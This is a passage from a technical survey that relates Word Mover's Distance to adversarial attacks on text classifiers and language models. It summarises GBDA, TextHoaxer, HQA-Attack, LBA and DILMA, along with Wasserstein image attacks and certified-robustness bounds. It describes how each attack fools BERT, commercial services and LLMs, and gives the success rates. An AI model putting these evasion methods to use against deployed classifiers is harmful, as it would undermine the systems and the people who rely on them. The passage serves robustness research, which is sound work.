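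Researchers have used the corrected distance for defence. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers on adversarial images and added $S_\varepsilon$ to the training loss to keep the network's representations of original and altered images close. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa and tried optimal transport as one of three distances. Both methods treat each whole image or text as a point and measure the distance between two batches of points, so they don't compare the words of one text with those of another.

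### Moving words or moving weight

So far, the attack has kept the weights fixed and moved the word vectors. It can instead fix the vectors at the embeddings of real words and move the weight. A text is then a list of weights over the whole vocabulary, and an attack might shift a little weight from "film" to "movie". *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls the first approach Lagrangian and the second Eulerian, terms from fluid mechanics.

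Weights are easier to optimise than positions. WMD is convex in the weights, because the average of two valid plans is a valid plan for the average weights. *Gradient Flows of Potential Energies in the Geometry of Sinkhorn Divergences* (2025) uses this to guarantee that a gradient method reaches the global minimum of a convex objective when the weights vary. It offers no such guarantee when the positions vary, and its method stops once the gradient is small. *Efficient Discretizations of Optimal Transport* (2021) derives gradients for both, so an attack could in principle change positions and weights together. But a neural classifier's loss is not convex in either, so the guarantee does not cover an attack's whole objective.

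The result of either approach still has to be converted back into text. When an attack moves the word vectors, they end up between words. Moving the weights instead produces fractions of words, such as three-fifths of a "film" and two-fifths of a "movie". A single list of weights for the whole text also has no word order, which most classifiers need.

Giving each position its own list of weights solves the problem of order. Let $\pi_i(w)$ be the weight of word $w$ at position $i$, and $e_w$ its embedding. If each position keeps its weight to itself, as in identity matching, the cost is

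$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_w \pi_i(w)\,\|u_i - e_w\|.$$

This is linear in the weights, so an attack could minimise it without a transport solver or smoothing. Shifting weight at position $i$ to word $w$ is worthwhile when $c$ times the resulting fall in the loss exceeds $\|u_i - e_w\|/n$. This rule resembles the earlier threshold but also accounts for how far away the actual replacement word is. The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) also optimises a table of this kind, but uses a different similarity term instead of WMD.

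### Wasserstein attacks on images

Attacks on images have used transport distances directly, moving weight in the form of brightness between fixed pixels. Researchers in this field usually call the distance the Wasserstein distance. *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020) explains that the earth mover's distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance whenever the transport cost is itself a distance, as it is for WMD.

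Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed the Wasserstein distance because it fits the way images change. Shifting an image one pixel to the right can change many pixel values completely, but it moves the brightness only a short way. Making all the pixels slightly greyer changes each value only a little, but some brightness has to travel across the image.

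They fix a budget and maximise the classifier's loss within it. Each round takes a gradient step and then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest image within the budget. An exact projection with a standard solver would be too slow to repeat every round, so they add a smoothing term and solve the problem with a modified Sinkhorn method. They also allow brightness to move only to nearby pixels, which makes the computation for each projection proportional to the size of the image.

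On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel. The accuracy of a network trained to be provably robust to small changes in every pixel fell only from 66% to 61%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that the projection was inaccurate. They drew two random lists of 400 weights, which were 0.797 apart, and projected one of them to within 0.5 of the other. The result should have been 0.5 away, but it was 0.267, 0.402 or 0.437 away, depending on the amount of smoothing. With a limit of 1.0, the list was already close enough and should not have moved, but the projection moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555 away. Reducing the smoothing further caused numerical errors.

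The projected images stay within the budget, so the attack is valid, but it leaves much of the budget unused. Wu and colleagues instead optimised the transport plan itself and computed the altered image from the plan's column sums, which makes the budget a single linear constraint. They add a penalty on transport, project each row of the plan separately under that penalty, and adjust the penalty by bisection until the plan meets the budget. This gives an exact projection in time $O(n^2 \log n)$ for $n$ pixels. With a budget of 0.005, their attack cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.4%, while the older attack left it at 65.6%.

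Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found further flaws. The distance compares images after scaling their total brightness to 1, so the distance between an image and a dimmed copy is zero. Dividing the brightness of handwritten digits by 30 made a supposedly robust model misclassify 86% of them. The original attack also forces pixels back into the valid range after projecting, which can push the image over the budget. It rarely did so at first because the attack often used less than half its budget. With stronger attacks, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average.

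Both flaws have counterparts in text. WMD uses word counts divided by text length, so writing out a whole review twice gives a distance of zero from the original, although a classifier that adds up evidence over the text may respond differently. Rounding each vector to the nearest real word corresponds to forcing pixels into range. Vectors that meet a WMD budget may exceed it after rounding, so an attack has to measure the distance again on the finished text.

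### A distance below which the label cannot change

The classifier kept 65.6% accuracy under the older image attack because the attack's search was weak, and a stronger search would have lowered it much further. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that no adversarial input exists within the budget. A proof can show this, and it is short for one simple kind of classifier.

Suppose the classifier averages the embeddings of a text into one vector $m(x)$ and computes the score

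$$s(x) = \mathbf{w} \cdot m(x) + b,$$

giving one label if the score is positive and the other if it is not. Take a text with a positive score and any altered version $x'$. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and the distance between the averages, the centroid distance, never exceeds WMD. So

$$s(x) - s(x') = \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(m(x) - m(x')\big) \;\le\; \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|m(x) - m(x')\| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\text{WMD}(x, x').$$

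To change the label, $s(x')$ must fall to zero or below, which requires

$$\text{WMD}(x, x') \;\ge\; \frac{s(x)}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

No attack can change the label at a smaller distance, whether it replaces, inserts, deletes or reorders words. The proof requires WMD and the classifier to use the same embeddings and word weights, so it fails if WMD drops stop words that the classifier uses. With more than two labels, the same argument applies to the difference in score between the current label and each other label, and the smallest of the resulting distances is the lower bound.

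For example, a score of 0.6 and a weight vector of length 2 give a floor of 0.3. In a 200-word review, an attack that replaces words one for one would have to move them by at least 60 units in total. Moving ten words 6 units each would be enough only if they all moved in the single most damaging direction. Real replacements rarely do, so an actual attack would need more.

This classifier is also an exception to the rule that minimising WMD changes few words. Every word has the same gradient, $\mathbf{w}/n$, so all of them reach the threshold at the same value of $c$. The objective has the same value whether one word moves a long way or every word moves slightly in the same direction.

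The proof extends to any score that averages some function of each word's embedding, if the function never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance. The floor is then $s(x)/K$. But the proof can't extend to classifiers that depend on word order, such as LSTMs and BERT. If such a classifier gives different labels to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", its label changes at a WMD of zero.

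For images, Wong and colleagues report that existing methods for certifying deep networks face a fundamental obstacle with Wasserstein distances and give bounds too loose to be useful. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) prove a guarantee in terms of Wasserstein distance for a simplified language model, but it covers changes in the mix of tasks the model receives, not edits to a single text.

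Recent guarantees for text use other measures of change. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) count the characters that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Their certificate has the same form as the floor on WMD. They divide the margin between two labels by a constant $G$, which limits how much one edit can change that margin, and round down to a whole number of edits. For a convolutional network, $G$ is the product of a limit for each layer. On news topics, 38.80% of test texts were correctly labelled and provably safe from any single edit, and 13.93% were correctly labelled and provably safe from any two edits.

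Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network, which is at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. Unlike WMD, edit distance depends on word order, so a guarantee is possible for networks whose output also depends on word order. But two characters is a small limit, since replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits. A guarantee for one measure also doesn't carry over to the other, because a single edit can turn "film" into "firm", whose embedding may be far from that of "film".

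Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify large language models against changes to a limited number of words. Their method shortens the input to its most informative words and makes many copies. In each copy it keeps $s$ of the $n$ remaining words at random and fills the gaps with similar words. It then discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

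$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The answer is certified if the winning label leads every other by more than $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the filled-in texts are. Because the vote uses a random sample of copies, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. It covers the voting system, not the underlying model.

The certificate depends heavily on $\gamma$. For a single changed word, $\Delta$ equals $s/n$, the share of words kept. One example in the paper keeps three of five words, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. If $\gamma$ were 1, the winning label would need a lead of more than 1.2, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1. The guarantee also treats replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym as the same amount of change, so it must hold even for replacements that should change the answer.

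## Optimisation attacks that use a close substitute

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), from a team at Facebook AI Research, describes GBDA, an attack that gives each position in the text its own list of word weights. GBDA measures similarity with BERTScore, a close substitute for WMD. Other attacks have access only to the classifier's final label and must search without its gradients. One of them, TextHoaxer, penalises word movements in almost the same way as WMD, although its designers don't mention WMD.

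### How GBDA works

GBDA optimises a table $\Theta$ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has ten million entries. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token's entry is 12 or 15 and all the others are zero, so with this vocabulary the original token has a probability of about 76% or 98%.

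Drawing a token from these probabilities is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient. GBDA therefore uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $g_{iw}$ to each entry and computes

$$\tilde\pi_i(w) = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{iw} + g_{iw})/T\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big((\Theta_{iw'} + g_{iw'})/T\big)}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in a real draw. The classifier receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so gradients can flow back to the table.

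The attack minimises the average, over random draws, of

$$\ell + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R).$$

The adversarial loss $\ell$ reaches zero when a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. NLL is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model, so it penalises unlikely wording. $R$ is the BERTScore similarity to the original. After 100 gradient steps with ten draws each, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the table and stops when one fools the classifier.

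The attack can also target a classifier whose gradients are hidden. To do this, it optimises the table against a GPT-2 classifier, draws up to 1,000 texts and submits them to BERT, which needs to return only a label. The results table gives accuracy before and after each attack, with Universal Sentence Encoder similarity in brackets.

| Texts | GPT-2, with gradients | BERT, with gradients | BERT, labels only |
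|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.8% to 6.6% (0.90) | 95.1% to 2.5% (0.82) | 95.1% to 8.8% (0.69) |
| Yelp | 97.8% to 2.9% (0.94) | 97.3% to 4.7% (0.92) | 97.3% to 2.6% (0.83) |
| IMDB | 93.8% to 7.6% (0.98) | 93.0% to 3.0% (0.92) | 93.0% to 8.5% (0.92) |

The labels-only version took 116 queries on average for an IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, which also needs the model's probabilities.

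The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, whose penalty matches WMD under identity matching, cut GPT-2's accuracy more than GBDA did on both news and Yelp, but its texts were less similar to the originals. The comparison doesn't show which penalty is better, because GBDA also has a fluency term and the two attacks may balance success and similarity differently.

The fluency term clearly improves the wording. Without it, a news item about Turkey and the European Union contains "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the item is readable, but the accession talks are with Barcelona instead of Turkey. Another example listed as a success changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a statement about pesticide limits. The model was classifying whether this statement followed from another, and the edit changed its output from contradiction to entailment, but many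 readers would change their answer too.

### BERTScore compared with WMD

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to compare machine translations and image captions with reference texts written by people. A network such as BERT gives every token in each text a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The word "bank" therefore gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, whereas WMD normally uses one fixed vector per word.

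Let $u_i$ be the vectors of the original text and $v_j$ those of the altered one, all scaled to length one. GBDA uses the recall form of BERTScore,

$$R = \sum_i w_i \max_j \; u_i \cdot v_j,$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rare tokens. Each original token finds its most similar token in the altered text, and several may choose the same one.

For vectors of length one, $\|u - v\|^2 = 2(1 - u \cdot v)$. Substituting this gives

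$$1 - R = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i w_i \min_j \|u_i - v_j\|^2.$$

GBDA's similarity penalty is one of the two sums in the relaxed WMD of Kusner and colleagues, but with squared distances, different weights and vectors that depend on context. It is therefore a relaxed transport cost, in which the words of the altered text don't have to receive any particular weight.

An attack can exploit this freedom. Suppose a review uses the word "film" twice and an attack replaces one of them with "soundtrack". If each word had a fixed vector, both original copies of "film" would match the surviving copy perfectly, and the penalty would be zero whatever the replacement was. WMD would be above zero, because one word's weight would have to move to "soundtrack". Context reduces the problem, because the two copies of "film" have somewhat different vectors and the new word changes the vectors around it. The relaxed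 WMD of Kusner and colleagues also gives some protection, because it computes a sum in each direction and takes the larger. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining recall with precision, which matches the altered words back to the original, but GBDA uses recall alone.

Context also lets BERTScore respond to word order, which WMD ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Pairs with the same meaning scored higher than pairs with different meanings about 69% of the time under BERTScore and 53% under BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences. Guessing would give 50%. BERTScore still handles factual errors poorly. It gave a high score to a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday", which is the same sort of error as replacing Turkey with Barcelona.

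WMD can also use contextual vectors. In *MoverScore*, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) computed a full transport plan between BERT vectors and compared several measures with human ratings of translations. The average correlation was 0.471 for WMD with word2vec vectors, 0.725 for WMD with BERT vectors and 0.719 for BERTScore. Nearly all the improvement came from the BERT vectors, since the full transport plan added very little over BERTScore.

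Zhang and colleagues then compared the two ways of matching under identical settings. Greedy matching correlated better than word-level WMD on all seven language pairs in the basic setup, and on five of seven with all of MoverScore's refinements. They concluded that WMD had no clear advantage for this purpose. Kilian Weinberger, one of the inventors of WMD, co-wrote the BERTScore paper. But the translations in these tests had not been optimised against the measure. An attack searches for bad texts that score well, so the constraints that greedy matching lacks may matter more there.

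### TextHoaxer

Ye, Miao and colleagues designed *TextHoaxer* (2022) to produce good adversarial texts from few queries when the classifier returns only labels. The attack first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. The resulting text is usually poor, so the attack then tries to bring it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

TextHoaxer records the changes in a perturbation matrix, with one row $r_i$ for the displacement of each word in embedding space. It uses counter-fitted embeddings, which their designers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each row also has a magnitude $\gamma_i$ and a direction $\rho_i$, so that $r_i = \gamma_i \rho_i$. The attack minimises

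$$-\lambda_1\,\text{sim}(x, x') + \lambda_2 \sum_i \|r_i\|^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_i |\gamma_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where sim is the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score. Ye and colleagues call the middle term the pairwise constraint and the last one the sparsity constraint. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.1.

When the attack has no gradients from the classifier, it moves the words in a random direction, maps them back to synonyms and checks whether the similarity rises. If it does, the attack moves the matrix in that direction, and if not, in the opposite direction. It uses the classifier only to confirm that the label is still wrong.

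Both penalties are close relatives of the identity-matching bound, $\text{WMD} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|r_i\|$. If every direction $\rho_i$ has length one, $|\gamma_i|$ is the distance that word $i$ moves, and the sparsity term is exactly $n$ times the bound. The pairwise term uses the same distances but squares them. If $k$ words change, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{WMD} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|r_i\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{k \sum_i \|r_i\|^2},$$

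so keeping the pairwise term small also keeps WMD small. The penalties can nevertheless rank changes differently, as three invented cases show.

| Change | Pairwise term | Sparsity term | Bound on WMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word moves 6 units in a 20-word text | 36 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Six words move 1 unit each in a 20-word text | 6 | 6 | 0.30 |
| One word moves 6 units in a 200-word text | 36 | 6 | 0.03 |

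Squaring penalises one distant replacement much more than several close ones. This should discourage terrible replacements like "TahitiNut", but it also favours spreading the change over more words. TextHoaxer also differs from the bound in not dividing its penalties by the length of the text, so it penalises a bad replacement as much in a long review as in a short one.

The sparsity term is meant to counteract the spreading, but the update rule printed by Ye and colleagues doesn't do this. Soft thresholding should set small magnitudes to zero. Their rule instead subtracts a small multiple of the thresholded value from the magnitude, which pulls large magnitudes down towards 0.1 and leaves smaller ones unchanged. The way the attack builds a new text probably does more to limit the number of changes, because it replaces the words with the largest displacements first and stops as soon as the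 label changes.

TextHoaxer also uses neither penalty to choose its final output. It returns the adversarial text with the highest encoder similarity. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, similarity averaged 67.3% on short film reviews, with 11.9% of words changed. An earlier genetic algorithm by Maheshwary and colleagues reached 62.5% and changed 14.5% of words. On IMDB the gap in similarity was smaller, with 84.7% for TextHoaxer and 83.2% for the genetic algorithm.

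Ye and colleagues don't report a run without the pairwise term, so its contribution is unknown. They asked people to rank the outputs of six attacks by similarity to the original. TextHoaxer and the genetic algorithm tied with an average rank of 3.39, so people didn't, on average, rank TextHoaxer's outputs as more similar to the original, despite its higher automatic score.

### HQA-Attack

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HQA-Attack*, removed both displacement penalties. Their attack maximises encoder similarity directly, as long as the label stays wrong.

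It starts with the same kind of random replacement and then repeats two stages. In the first, it puts original words back, each time choosing the word that raises similarity most, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label. In the second, it improves each remaining replacement by sampling five synonyms, keeping the best one that preserves the wrong label, and sampling five synonyms of that word. The attack uses the similarity scores to choose a direction in embedding space, then picks a synonym of the original word that lies in that direction. Otherwise, embedding distance only affects the order in which the attack revisits the words.

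With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, HQA-Attack outscored TextHoaxer on all five classification datasets. On news topics, HQA-Attack had a similarity of 73.8% and a change rate of 11.0%, compared with 63.2% and 15.8% for TextHoaxer. On IMDB, HQA-Attack had a similarity of 89.2% and a change rate of 3.6%, compared with 84.7% and 5.2%.

Much of the attack's improvement over its random start comes from restoring original words. In news texts altered to fool a convolutional network, the random start changed 43.5% of the words and had a similarity of 30.5%. Restoring words and then choosing the remaining replacements at random cut the changes to 11.3% and raised similarity to 79.3%. The full attack changed 8.8% of the words and had a similarity of 82.7%. Restoring words also lowers the identity-matching bound on WMD, though the attack never computes it.

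Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. On Google Cloud, HQA-Attack reached 81.8% similarity and changed 7.1% of words. TextHoaxer changed 7.2% of words but reached only 76.1% similarity.

### LBA and its checks by a language model

A thousand queries is still a lot for one text, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) allowed as few as 50 for a short film review and 400 for an IMDB review. These limits include the queries used to find the random starting text. Guo, Zhong and colleagues argue that earlier attacks waste queries by choosing one word at a time without revisiting earlier choices.

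LBA searches by random sampling, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step proposes a new synonym at one of the positions changed in the starting text. The attack scores each proposal before querying the classifier and usually discards weak ones, but it sometimes accepts them so that the search doesn't get stuck. The score is the product of two quantities. The first estimates how likely the position is to affect the label, based on how often changing it has done so. The second measures quality as a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.50 on reducing the change rate, 0.25 on encoder similarity, 0.15 on avoiding new grammatical errors and 0.10 on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model. The printed formula adds the perplexity term, which would reward less fluent text, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

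The table shows the results against BERT with the smallest budgets. Each cell gives the change rate, followed by encoder similarity.

| Texts | Queries | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 21.6%, 0.79 | 25.2%, 0.76 | 14.0%, 0.85 |
| News topics | 100 | 25.4%, 0.79 | 33.7%, 0.72 | 14.3%, 0.85 |
| Yelp | 200 | 17.2%, 0.86 | 23.7%, 0.79 | 8.2%, 0.93 |
| IMDB | 400 | 14.1%, 0.90 | 17.9%, 0.86 | 4.2%, 0.97 |

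All three attacks start from the same random texts, so they have the same success rates, from 78% on news to 97% on Yelp. LBA has a large advantage, and HQA-Attack does worse than TextHoaxer when few queries are available.

The results with more queries are harder to interpret. For IMDB reviews and 1,000 queries, Guo and colleagues report that LBA changes 3.7% of words and HQA-Attack 10.1%, but Liu and colleagues had reported 3.6% for HQA-Attack with the same dataset, type of classifier and nominal budget. The papers used different samples of reviews, and may also have used different trained copies of BERT or counted the starting queries differently. LBA's lead at this budget may therefore depend on the setup.

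Guo and colleagues also tested the attack on language models. With 50 queries per short film review, it succeeded on 89.6% of texts against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a GPT-4o-mini model. It changed 19.8% of the words to fool the GPT-4o-mini model, compared with 11.4% for Vicuna.

A text with a low change rate can still contain an absurd replacement. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". Guo and colleagues therefore added two checks that use GPT-4o. The consistency rate is the share of adversarial texts to which GPT-4o gives the original correct label. The fully understood rate is the share that GPT-4o labels as fully understood. These are the results for the texts from the smallest budgets.

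| Texts | GPT-4o accuracy on originals | Consistency, TextHoaxer | Consistency, LBA | Fully understood, TextHoaxer | Fully understood, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| News topics | 89.4% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 46.9% | 68.0% |

LBA is ahead throughout, but its lead in consistency on short reviews is negligible, even though it changed far fewer words than TextHoaxer. GPT-4o gave a third of LBA's altered short reviews a different label from the original. Some of these may have fooled GPT-4o without changing meaning, since language models are also vulnerable to these attacks. That probably doesn't explain all of them, because ten volunteers gave LBA's altered short reviews the original label only 70.4% of the time, with 100 queries per text.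 The low rates of full understanding are another bad sign, especially on news, where GPT-4o fully understood fewer than one text in six despite an average encoder similarity of 0.85.

### Why these attacks did not minimise WMD

None of the four attack papers discusses WMD, so none gives a reason for rejecting it. The Facebook team says it chose BERTScore because it is differentiable and takes context into account, whereas filters based on word2vec or GloVe tend to allow replacements that don't fit the sentence. Zhang and colleagues preferred greedy matching for its simplicity and found no consistent benefit from WMD. Ye and colleagues justify their penalties by arguing that smaller movements and fewer changed words should preserve more of the meaning. HQA-Attack and LBA were mainly designed to save queries.

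Differentiability is a good reason to choose BERTScore over a score that has no gradient, but it doesn't rule out WMD, which has a gradient almost everywhere and a smooth version. Speed doesn't seem decisive either. BERTScore took about 5 milliseconds per sentence pair on a graphics processor, longer than exact WMD took in the timings by Backurs and colleagues. At the WMD speeds they measured, computing it for the roughly 1,000 loss evaluations in a GBDA run would add at most about four seconds to the 20 the run already takes.

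Context is a stronger reason, but it favours contextual vectors over fixed ones, not greedy matching over transport. GBDA could have used MoverScore, which combines BERT vectors with a full transport plan. It probably used BERTScore for convenience. GBDA already ran a language model for its fluency term, and the same model supplied the vectors for BERTScore, which then required only a maximum for each token. Unfamiliarity with WMD is a less likely explanation, because Chuan Guo, the first author of the GBDA paper, may well be the Chuan Guo who co-wrote *Supervised Word Mover's Distance* (Huang, Guo and colleagues), which extended WMD.

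Researchers had even less technical reason to avoid WMD in label-only attacks. An attacker can compute it without a gradient or any queries to the target model, so it uses none of the query budget. They probably chose the Universal Sentence Encoder because of how attacks are compared. TextHoaxer, HQA-Attack and LBA all use the encoder to guide the search, and their designers report its similarity score as evidence of quality. An attack that minimised WMD instead might score worse on that measure even if readers preferred its texts.

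## Training a model to write adversarial texts

GBDA, TextHoaxer and the other attacks described so far start a new search for every text. A model attack instead trains a second network, $g$, which can then alter any text in a single pass. Gong and colleagues suggested that such a network could also minimise WMD.

### From images to text

Baluja and Fischer trained their adversarial transformation networks with a loss that has two terms. The first is the distance between the original and altered images, multiplied by $\beta$, and the second is for the change in the classifier's ranking of the classes. If the classifier's top guesses for a handwritten 3 are 3, 8 and 5, a network trained to make the classifier choose 7 should change the ranking to 7, 3, 8, 5.

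Lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one network's success rate at fooling a digit classifier from 69.1% to 95.9%, but distorted the digits more. Baluja and Fischer write that the distance should ideally match human perception, though they found the $L_2$ distance sufficient for images.

For text, WMD could take its place. With $A$ as the adversarial loss from the earlier WMD objective, the training problem becomes

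$$\min_g \; \sum_x \big[\beta\,\text{WMD}(x, g(x)) + A(g(x))\big],$$

where the sum runs over the training texts. Training $g$ by gradient descent requires a distance that can be differentiated, which WMD is almost everywhere and Sinkhorn smoothing makes it everywhere that matters in practice. It also requires a way to pass gradients through the choice of words. A generator computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and writes the word with the highest score. A tiny change to the generator's weights usually leaves that word the same, so the gradient is zero.

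A common solution is soft-argmax, which turns the scores at position $t$ into probabilities $p_t(w)$, concentrated on the top few words, and passes on the average embedding

$$\hat z_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\, e_w.$$

GBDA uses Gumbel-softmax, the noisy version of this. The classifier and WMD can both take $\hat z_t$ as input, and $\hat z_t$ changes smoothly with the generator's weights.

However, averaging the embeddings can understate the distance. In the earlier plane example, "not" lies at (2,2), halfway between "the" at (0,0) and "great" at (4,4). Suppose the original has "not" and the generator gives "the" and "great" a probability of one half each. The average embedding is also at (2,2), so the distance is zero, even though either word the generator might write is 2.8 units from "not". Averaging the distances instead, as in the earlier formula that gives each position its own list of word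 weights, gives the correct 2.8. Making the probabilities more concentrated also helps.

The generator and the distance may also use different vocabularies, since many generators write fragments of words, while GloVe has vectors for whole words. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) solved a similar problem with a fixed matrix that converts probabilities over the generator's vocabulary into probabilities over another model's vocabulary. This let the generator learn from a classifier, a similarity model and a language detector that all split text differently from the generator. When trained without the similarity model, the generator changed "raw cashews" to "raw cashiers" in a review.

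### Generators trained on a transport distance

Researchers have used transport distances to train text generators for other purposes. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator to produce realistic sentences from random noise. "Adversarial" in the title refers to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Extended versions of the generator also rewrite existing sentences, for example in a different style, but none is meant to fool a text classifier.

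A convolutional network turns each sentence into a feature vector. The feature-mover's distance is the smallest weighted average distance between the vectors of real and generated sentences that any transport plan between the two batches can achieve. Every sentence in a batch has the same weight, and the distance between two vectors is one minus their cosine similarity. Training adjusts the convolutional network to increase the feature-mover's distance and the generator to reduce it. Soft-argmax approximates the choice of each word so that gradients can pass back to the generator.

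Chen and colleagues find the transport plan by solving a series of smoothed problems. Each problem penalises departures from the previous plan, and the plans approach the exact optimum. They compute the gradient directly from the final plan, as with Sinkhorn smoothing.

A text generator can learn from a transport distance computed over whole sentences rather than words. This distance can be small for a batch even if no generated sentence resembles any particular original.

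Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Learning via Optimal Transport*, came much closer to what an attack would need. They trained translation and summarisation models with a transport distance between the words of two texts, citing WMD as a forerunner. One of their losses compares the model's output with the correct output, and another compares it with the model's input. The second loss is the distance term of the training problem above, except that it uses cosine distances between words.

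On news sentences from Gigaword, adding the first loss raised the summariser's score for word overlap with the reference headline from 33.4 to 35.8, and adding the second raised it to 36.2. For German–English translation, training took about 6 days instead of 5.5, so speed is not a serious obstacle to training on WMD.

Chen and colleagues warn that transport losses cannot train a language model alone because these losses ignore word order, so they also keep the usual loss, which rewards the model for predicting each correct word. An adversarial generator would need something similar. Attacks that replace words one at a time keep most of the original order, but a generator writes the whole text and could scramble its word order without increasing WMD.

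### DILMA

The closest working counterpart to a WMD-trained generator is DILMA, from Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*. It adjusts a language model to minimise

$$\beta\,\big(1 - DL(x', x)\big)^2 - \log\big(1 - C_y(x')\big),$$

where $C_y$ is the probability that a stand-in classifier gives to the correct label. $DL$ is a neural network's estimate of the edit distance in words, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. The first term is smallest when exactly one word changes, so unlike WMD it also penalises a perfect copy.

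Fursov and colleagues need a neural network to estimate edit distance because an edit count has no useful gradient. They trained it on about two million pairs of sequences. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (2020), which describes an earlier attack, reports an average error of 0.15 for a similar network whose output runs from 0 to 1. If that scale is the share of words changed, the error is one or two words in a ten-word sentence. Because the estimate comes from a neural network, an attack may also find texts for which it is badly wrong. WMD has an exact formula and would avoid this problem.

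For each text, the attack goes through these steps:

1. The language model computes probabilities for the word at each position.
2. The attack samples an altered text with Gumbel-softmax.
3. It computes the loss and updates the model's last layers.
4. It samples several texts from the updated model and returns to the first step.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the text with the fewest edits among those that fool the stand-in classifier.

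The attack then tries this text on the real target, a RoBERTa classifier. Fursov and colleagues ran the attack with and without the distance term. Their main measure, normalised accuracy drop (NAD), scores a text 0 if the label stays the same and otherwise 1 divided by the number of edits. An attack that changed every label with a single edit would average 1.

| Texts | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with distance term | NAD without | NAD with |
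|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95% | 82% | 86% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Requests to a dialogue system | 89% | 57% | 58% | 0.237 | 0.241 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94% | 57% | 53% | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 89% | 77% | 76% | 0.045 | 0.052 |

The distance term makes little difference. Dividing NAD by the drop in accuracy gives a rough measure of how few edits a successful attack needs. This ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.24 on news, which suggests fewer edits, but stays at 0.51 on SST-2. The last step may explain the small effect, because it selects the text with the fewest edits even when the loss has no distance term. A WMD term might have just as little effect if the attack also picked its final text by WMD.

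Limiting the number of edits did not reliably preserve meaning. DILMA turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which most readers would take as praise. When crowd workers labelled altered SST-2 sentences, their majority answer matched the original label only about 70% of the time. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on SST-2 may therefore be correct, because the edits had changed the sentence's sentiment.

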